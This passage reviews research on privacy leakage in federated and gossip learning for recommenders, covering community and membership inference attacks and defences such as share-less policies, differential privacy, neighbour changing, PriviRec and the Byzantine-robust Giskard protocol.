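Averaging over rounds raised the attack's accuracy from 17.6% to 45% when 20% of participants colluded, which is not far below the server's accuracy and changes the case for gossip learning. In the 2023 version of the paper, the researchers had argued that gossip resists the attack for any reasonable number of colluders. They estimated that colluders would have to control at least 812 of the 1,083 Foursquare participants to observe everyone all the time, and found that going from 10% to 20% of colluders brought no improvement. But colluders don't need to observe everyone all the time if they can combine observations from different moments. On MovieLens, 20% is about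 190 participants. That would be a large conspiracy of separate people, but in a network that anyone can join, one person might run many of the participants.

The risk is also more uneven than the averages suggest. In the 2023 experiments on Foursquare, half of the lone peers identified nobody, while the most successful 1% found at least 40% of their community. The server's median was 38%, and in 1% of cases it found all 50 people. It did best early in training. On MovieLens, its accuracy in the 2023 experiments peaked at 53.8%, then dropped to 36.2% by round 10 and 10% by round 200. The researchers attribute this to early models reflecting individual taste more strongly. The later drop does little to protect participants, because a curious server can run the attack in the first few rounds.

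The same experiments include PEPPER under the name Pers-Gossip (identified from the reference list). It leaked slightly more than gossip with random neighbours. The best average accuracy for a lone attacking peer was 15% compared with 12.8% on MovieLens, and 13.4% compared with 10.4% on Gowalla. This is to be expected, because PEPPER participants tend to send their models to people with similar taste, and each attacker in these tests was looking for people with taste like her own. An attacker looking for some other group would probably gain less from PEPPER's choice of neighbours.

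The gossip results on Foursquare and Gowalla are weaker than they look because the researchers understate the success rate of random guessing. That rate should be $K/N$, the size of the community divided by the number of users. With $K = 50$, it is 5.3% for MovieLens, as the researchers report, but 4.6% for Foursquare and 7.0% for Gowalla, where they report 3.6% and 5%. Against the corrected baseline, the lone peer's results for PRME on Gowalla, 5.8% and 6.6%, are below chance. The claim that a single peer does about three times better than guessing holds on MovieLens but shouldn't be generalized to all three datasets. The server's results are so far above chance that the error hardly affects them.

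### What the defences cost

A participant can keep the user embedding at home and share only the item embeddings and the rest of the model. This "share less" policy, which Yuan and colleagues had proposed against membership inference, also discourages training from moving the item embeddings too far:

$$L = L_{rec} + \tau \sum_{j \in V_u} \lVert e_{j,u} - e_j \rVert_2$$

$L_{rec}$ is the usual training error, and $V_u$ is the set of items the user has interacted with. $e_j$ is the embedding the server sent, and $e_{j,u}$ is the user's changed copy. A larger $\tau$ keeps the copies closer to the original. Gossip learning has no shared original, so the participant's own previous embedding takes its place.

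On MovieLens this lowered the server's accuracy from 57.4% to 39.4%, which is still more than seven times chance. The item embeddings evidently reveal a lot, since training on Alice's films changes those films' embeddings. The policy worked much better against collusion by 20% of peers, cutting accuracy from 45% to 16%, but it hardly helped against a single peer. In the abstract, the researchers recommend sharing less as the better trade-off "especially in GL" (gossip learning), but the evidence for that comes mostly from the results against colluding peers.

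The loss of utility was moderate. In the 2023 version, it averaged 8.6% in federated learning, with a worst case of about 25%. In gossip learning, it averaged 2.4% with random neighbours and 5.8% with PEPPER. The policy occasionally improved the recommendations: PRME gained 7% on Foursquare with random neighbours, perhaps because each participant's model stayed closer to their own habits. The attack then also did slightly better. A model that predicts Alice well also reveals more about her to an attacker, and no choice of parameters to share fully avoids that.

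Differential privacy did far worse. Each participant limited the size of their gradients and added random noise during training, so that they didn't have to trust anyone else to add it. In federated learning on MovieLens, this divided utility by 2.92 at ε = 100, a setting too weak to give any practical guarantee. In gossip learning at ε = 1,000, the hit ratio fell to 30%, and a lone peer still identified 11.2% of the community, compared with 12.8% without noise. If the researchers measured hit ratio as they did for PEPPER, a random ranking would reach about 20%, so the noise removed most of the system's usefulness and gave almost no protection.

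Noise is hard to use well in this setting because each person has only a few records and must hide them alone, and fewer than a thousand people take part. It could work much better in a service with millions of users and a trusted party to add noise once to the total. In the 2023 version, the researchers still recommended adding noise, but choosing the amount by how well the attack performs instead of by ε, much as ALP tuned the protection of location traces.

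An obvious objection to the attack is that secure aggregation would leave the server with no individual models to rank. Belal and colleagues reply that secure aggregation fits badly with gossip learning, which has no server to add the models up. It also interferes with personalization, because PEPPER has to score each model separately to decide how much weight to give it and whether to keep its sender as a neighbour, which it can't do from a sum of many models. Finally, secure aggregation makes Byzantine participants harder to detect.

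The reply is convincing for PEPPER and similar systems, but weaker for an ordinary federated recommender, which needs only the average of the participants' models. The researchers pointed out in 2023 that others had recovered individual updates from securely aggregated ones under certain conditions, but that takes much more work than sorting models by score. The 57.4% figure applies to a server that receives every participant's model in the clear, and an operator could begin to protect its users from this attack by not collecting models in that form.

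## Why some networks leak more, and protocols designed to leak less, 2024 to 2026

In the experiments on recommender systems, a single curious peer learned far less than a curious server. But researchers disagree about whether removing the server helps privacy in general, mostly because they assume different attackers.

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, argued that removing the server makes privacy worse. In federated learning, an ordinary participant sees only the average of everyone's updates. Without a server, participants receive their neighbours' models individually, so each of them gains some of the server's power to spy. Those models also reveal more about their owners, because they have mixed less with other people's. In a chain of five participants who average with their neighbours, an update from one end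 reaches the other with only 1/54 of its weight. In their tests, a curious peer inferred membership more accurately than in federated learning. They concluded that only a network connecting every participant to every other could offer comparable privacy, and that such a network would lose the practical advantages of having no server.

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion by treating the server as the attacker. A curious server sees every participant's gradient, while a curious peer sees only those of its neighbours. The researchers proved that the server learns at least as much as the peer on average, and confirmed this by reconstructing photos from gradients in a group of ten. However, they also proved that under secure aggregation, a server that sees only the total learns no more than a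 peer that sees only a sum over its neighbours, which agrees with Pasquini and colleagues. If people can trust the server, or secure aggregation keeps it from seeing individual updates, removing the server doesn't improve privacy.

The proof also covers only what an attacker learns from direct neighbours. This is too optimistic, as El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) by reconstructing data from participants several links away. Repeated averaging carries traces of distant participants' data to the attacker, who can sometimes separate them.

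More recent work examines how much protection decentralization adds when participants also use noise. *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) states that decentralization alone does not give enough protection, but can strengthen differential privacy because the noise spreads through the network along with the models. That paper and *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) both calculate tighter guarantees for existing algorithms, so participants can add less noise for the same ε.

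### Merging more models and changing neighbours

Pasquini and Ji had both tested fixed networks, in which participants keep the same neighbours, but neighbours often change in real gossip systems. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, including Ben Mokhtar, examined how these changes affect leakage in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), which appeared at the Middleware conference in 2025.

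The researchers tried two ways of mixing models faster. The first is a protocol called Send-All-Merge-Once (SAMO), in which each participant stores incoming models until their device next wakes up, rather than merging each one as it arrives. The device then averages the stored models with its own, trains once, and sends the result to every neighbour instead of just one. The second method changes the network by having each participant, on waking up, swap places with a random neighbour and take over that neighbour's connections.

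To measure the leak, the researchers used membership inference. Their attacker looks at the probabilities a model gives to the possible labels for a record, and scores how sure the model is of the right one with a quantity called modified prediction entropy:

$$M = -(1-P(y))\log P(y) - \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y')\log(1-P(y'))$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the record's correct label, and the sum runs over the incorrect labels. With only two labels, the score is 0.02 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.41 if it gives it 0.6. The attacker treats any score below a threshold as a sign of membership.

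This attacker is passive but sees every participant's model at regular intervals, which no ordinary peer could do. The researchers also choose the best threshold using the victim's own training records, which a real attacker would be trying to discover. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and use it to find the worst case for this type of attack. A more elaborate attack might find more.

They simulated 150 participants (60 for CIFAR-100) on four datasets: the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, and Purchase100, a table of shopping records. With five neighbours each, SAMO's best model accuracy ranged from 35.4% to 88.4% across the datasets, compared with 29.9% to 82.6% for ordinary gossip. The attack's accuracy was similar, at 62.7% to 92.9% with SAMO and 63.5% to 94.1% without. SAMO gives somewhat better models for a similar leak, but it sends each model to five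 participants instead of one.

Changing neighbours made a larger difference. These are the ranges across the four datasets with SAMO and only two neighbours each, measured when the models were most accurate:

| Network | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 15.8% to 76.4% | 72.0% to 98.8% | 2.0% to 91.8% |
| Changing | 30.4% to 80.9% | 67.0% to 94.6% | 2.0% to 20.3% |

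The last column describes a cautious attacker, who mistakes at most 1% of the records outside the training data for training records. In the worst case, this attacker found 91.8% of the training records in a fixed network but only 20.3% in a changing one. The lowest figure is 2.0% for both, so the benefit of a changing network depends heavily on the dataset. An attacker who tolerates more mistakes can still guess correctly up to 94.6% of the time in a changing network, compared with 50% for random guessing.

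Having more neighbours also helped, and it made changing the network matter less. On CIFAR-10, ten changing neighbours gave nearly the same results as 25 fixed ones, with 2.5 times fewer messages. The researchers also tested unusual records by planting some with wrong labels, which a model can fit only by memorising them. The attack sometimes found all the planted records. Changing neighbours reduced the attack's peak success greatly on Purchase100 but only marginally on most other datasets.

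Uneven data increased the leak throughout training. When the researchers gave participants very different mixtures of Purchase100 categories, the best model accuracy also fell from 77.4% to 52.4%. Changing neighbours helped but did not make up the difference. This is a problem for recommender systems such as PEPPER, which are designed for users who differ.

Early overfitting, when a model fits its owner's records much better than new ones, had a lasting effect on leakage. On Purchase100, the attack still worked even after the models had become better at handling new records. Defenses therefore have to start in the first rounds, for instance by lowering the learning rate or delaying the first merges.

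Changing neighbours also worked well with differential privacy. On Purchase100, a network with changing neighbours at ε = 50 had higher model accuracy and lower attack success than a fixed network at ε = 25. The formal guarantee is weaker at ε = 50, but neither value guarantees much privacy.

One possible disadvantage of changing neighbours is that, over time, Alice sends her model to many more people, any of whom may be curious. The study measures how much each model leaks but not how many strangers receive one, because it assumes an attacker who already sees every model and so gains nothing from the wider sharing. In the community inference experiments, colluding peers did much better once they combined observations from different rounds, which suggests that the extra exposure could matter.

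### How quickly differences fade

Touat and colleagues explain the benefit of changing neighbours with a simplified model, in which nobody trains and all participants average at the same moment. With $k$ neighbours, everyone's new weight is the average of $k+1$ weights, including their own. A matrix $W$ describes this step. Its entries are $1/(k+1)$ on the diagonal and wherever two participants are neighbours, and zero elsewhere. If $\theta$ lists everyone's weights and $\bar\theta$ is their average, then

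$$\lVert W\theta - \bar\theta\mathbf{1}\rVert_2 \le \lambda_2\,\lVert \theta - \bar\theta\mathbf{1}\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$. The smaller $\lambda_2$ is, the faster the participants' models become alike.

For example, suppose 150 participants stand in a fixed ring and average with the person on each side. Then

$$\lambda_2 = \frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi/150)}{3} \approx 0.9994,$$

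so differences can fade by as little as 0.06% a step, and halving them can take about 1,200 steps. The slowest case is when weights are high on one side of the ring and low on the other, because nearly everyone's neighbours then agree with them. In a complete network, where everyone averages with everyone, $\lambda_2$ is zero and all differences vanish in one step.

When neighbours change, each step uses a different matrix, and there is no simple formula for the second eigenvalue of the product of these matrices. The researchers computed it in 50 simulated runs and found that it fell much faster than in fixed networks with the same number of neighbours. This faster fall means that Alice's model soon resembles the average and keeps less that is specific to her. In real training, however, each round adds new traces of her data, so the eigenvalue can't predict how successful an attack will be.

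### Hiding individual contributions in a sum

Mixing reduces the leak but does not guarantee any limit on it. Ben Mokhtar and her colleagues have also designed protocols that hide each person's contribution. *Secure Federated Graph-Filtering for Recommender Systems* (Nicolas, Sabater and colleagues, 2025) presents PriviRec, which brings back a server but reveals only sums of people's contributions to it. A version of the work appeared at the CIKM conference later that year.

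PriviRec recommends items that often occur together in people's histories. The participants first use secure aggregation to count how many people chose each item. Each device then builds a table with an entry for every pair of items. The entry is $1/d_u$ if the user chose both and zero otherwise, where $d_u$ is the number of items in the user's history. Secure aggregation adds up the tables, and the server adjusts the total for popularity:

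$$\tilde P = V^{-1/2}\Big(\sum_u \frac{1}{d_u} R_u^{\top}R_u\Big)V^{-1/2}$$

$R_u$ is the user's history as a row of ones and zeros, and $V$ holds the item counts on its diagonal.

Suppose Alice has watched films A and B, and Bob has watched only B. Alice contributes 1/2 to the entry for the pair, and Bob contributes nothing. One person has watched A and two have watched B, so the adjusted entry is 0.5/√(1 × 2), or about 0.35. The server sends the finished table to everyone, and Bob's device multiplies it by his own history to give film A a score of 0.35.

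Some recommenders also need the strongest patterns of taste in the data, known as the top singular vectors. To find them, the server sends out a rough guess, each device multiplies it by its own data, and secure aggregation adds up the results. The server turns the total into a better guess and repeats the process, usually two to five times. The PriviRec-k variant reduces communication by using these patterns to approximate the full table instead of sending it.

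Accuracy barely changes, because the sums are the same as those a central service would compute. For one leading recommender, the ranking quality score on Gowalla was 0.1595 with PriviRec and 0.1597 with central data. These tests used up to about 52,600 users, compared with roughly 1,000 in the PEPPER experiments. The main drawback is the amount of communication. On Gowalla, each participant exchanges about 1,679 million numbers with PriviRec and 246 million with PriviRec-k, compared with an estimated 4,534 million for a federated graph neural network. At four bytes per number, even PriviRec-k needs about a gigabyte per person.

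Nicolas and colleagues assume that everyone is honest-but-curious and that nobody drops out. Their protocol protects individual contributions, but the finished table can still reveal information about users, contrary to their claim that it "does not give information about users". In the example, only Alice has watched film A, so anyone who knows this can look up A in the table and see that she has also watched B. If A were an obscure clinic, its row would reveal every other place she had visited.

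Differential privacy could limit this, but the paper leaves it to future work. Much the same team had already developed part of the solution. Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially private and decentralized randomized power method*, add noise to each round of the search for patterns. The amount depends on how far one change in the data could move the result. If $X$ is the current guess, with a row of $p$ numbers for each item, earlier methods used the bound on the left, while theirs uses the one on the right:

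$$\sqrt{p}\,\max_{i,j}|X_{ij}| \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i \lVert X_{i:}\rVert_2$$

If the largest row is (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the old bound is 1.0 and the new one is about 0.53, so nearly half the noise required by the old bound is unnecessary. The researchers also corrected mistakes in a privacy proof that several earlier papers had repeated. In a recommender system, their guarantee protects a single choice, such as one film, not a person's whole history. With secure aggregation, participants can add the noise jointly instead of trusting a server to do it, without losing accuracy compared with the centralized version.

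Secure aggregation usually needs a server to coordinate it and handle disconnections. Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025), in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, replace secure aggregation with noise that each participant adds and later cancels while gradually releasing their own value. If nobody leaves permanently, the average is about as accurate as one computed by a trusted central party. When participants do leave, less uncancelled noise remains than with earlier methods.

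### Finding the middle without seeing the models

All these protocols assume that participants follow the rules. The usual way to catch someone who sends a harmful model is to compare it with the others, but nobody may do this when the models are confidential. Adding noise to each model makes detection even harder, because honest participants' models then differ more from one another and a harmful one stands out less.

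*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), which Ben Mokhtar again co-authored, is designed to provide both kinds of protection without a server. The attacker may control just under a quarter of the participants, but must choose them before the protocol starts. These participants can collude, lie about their models and break the protocol in any other way.

Giskard replaces the average with the median, which a few extreme values can't move far. Finding a median normally means sorting everyone's values, which is very slow under encryption. In Giskard, participants instead say whether their value for each model weight is at or below a threshold, and the number who say yes determines the next threshold.

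Suppose five participants have weights of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 100, and Giskard searches for the median between −2 and 2. Nobody is at or below 0, so the median is higher. Two are at or below 1, still not a majority. Four are at or below 1.5, and three are at or below 1.25. The median therefore lies between 1 and 1.25, and Giskard returns the midpoint, 1.125. The true median is 1.1, while the average is 20.86. The participant with 100 can lie in every answer, but each lie changes the count by at most one.

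To keep its answers secret, each device splits them into random-looking shares and sends these to a small, randomly chosen committee. Dishonest members can reconstruct an answer only if enough of them combine their shares. The committee also has to check that each hidden answer $b$ is 0 or 1, since a dishonest device could otherwise submit 1,000 yeses. It computes $b(1-b)$ on the shares and reveals only that result, which is zero for both valid answers. Invalid answers count as 0.

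The committee adds up its answers, still in shares, and passes the total to a committee above it. The committee at the top adds noise and reveals only the noisy count. This gives differential privacy for all of a participant's data, not just a single record. The noise reduces the number of dishonest participants the protocol can withstand, because it distorts the count just as false answers do.

Before noise, the result for each weight stays within a fixed distance of the honest participants' average:

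$$|\hat M - \bar x_H| \le \sqrt{\frac{n-f}{\lceil n/2\rceil - f}}\;\sigma_H + \frac{q}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants, $f$ is the number who are Byzantine, $\sigma_H$ is the standard deviation of the honest weights, and $q$ is the precision of the search. If 24 of 100 participants are Byzantine, the result differs from the honest average by at most about 1.7 standard deviations plus half the precision. This guarantee is strong only when honest participants have similar data.

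In a test with 100 participants, a quarter of them malicious, a model trained with Giskard's median reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits when the data were moderately uneven. When the data were extremely uneven, accuracy fell to 18% under the same attack, while a more sophisticated method called CAF still reached 97%. However, CAF needs calculations that would be too slow on hidden data. The test was also harsher than Giskard's own setting, because the attackers could see every honest update.

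Giskard has a clearer advantage when everyone needs differential privacy, because it adds noise to the counts rather than to each person's model. In a simulation with 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine, it was the most accurate method in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and ε. Under the attack where its lead was largest, it reached 63.1% accuracy at ε = 100, compared with 16.0% for CAF with noise on every model. Under another attack, Giskard stayed near 91% at ε = 10, about 56 percentage points ahead.

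The protocol still requires far too much communication for training. The abstract reports a reduction of "close to three orders of magnitude" in each participant's communication. This is a 722-fold reduction compared with a single-committee design, calculated for a million participants with 1% of them Byzantine. At 20%, the reduction is only about 14-fold. With 10% Byzantine, the busiest participant handles 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million, mostly to generate the noise. These amounts are for the median of a single weight. Communication grows in proportion to the number of weights, so even the small image model from the mixing study, with 124,000 weights, would require the busiest participant in a network of 1,000 to handle about 49 petabytes per training round.
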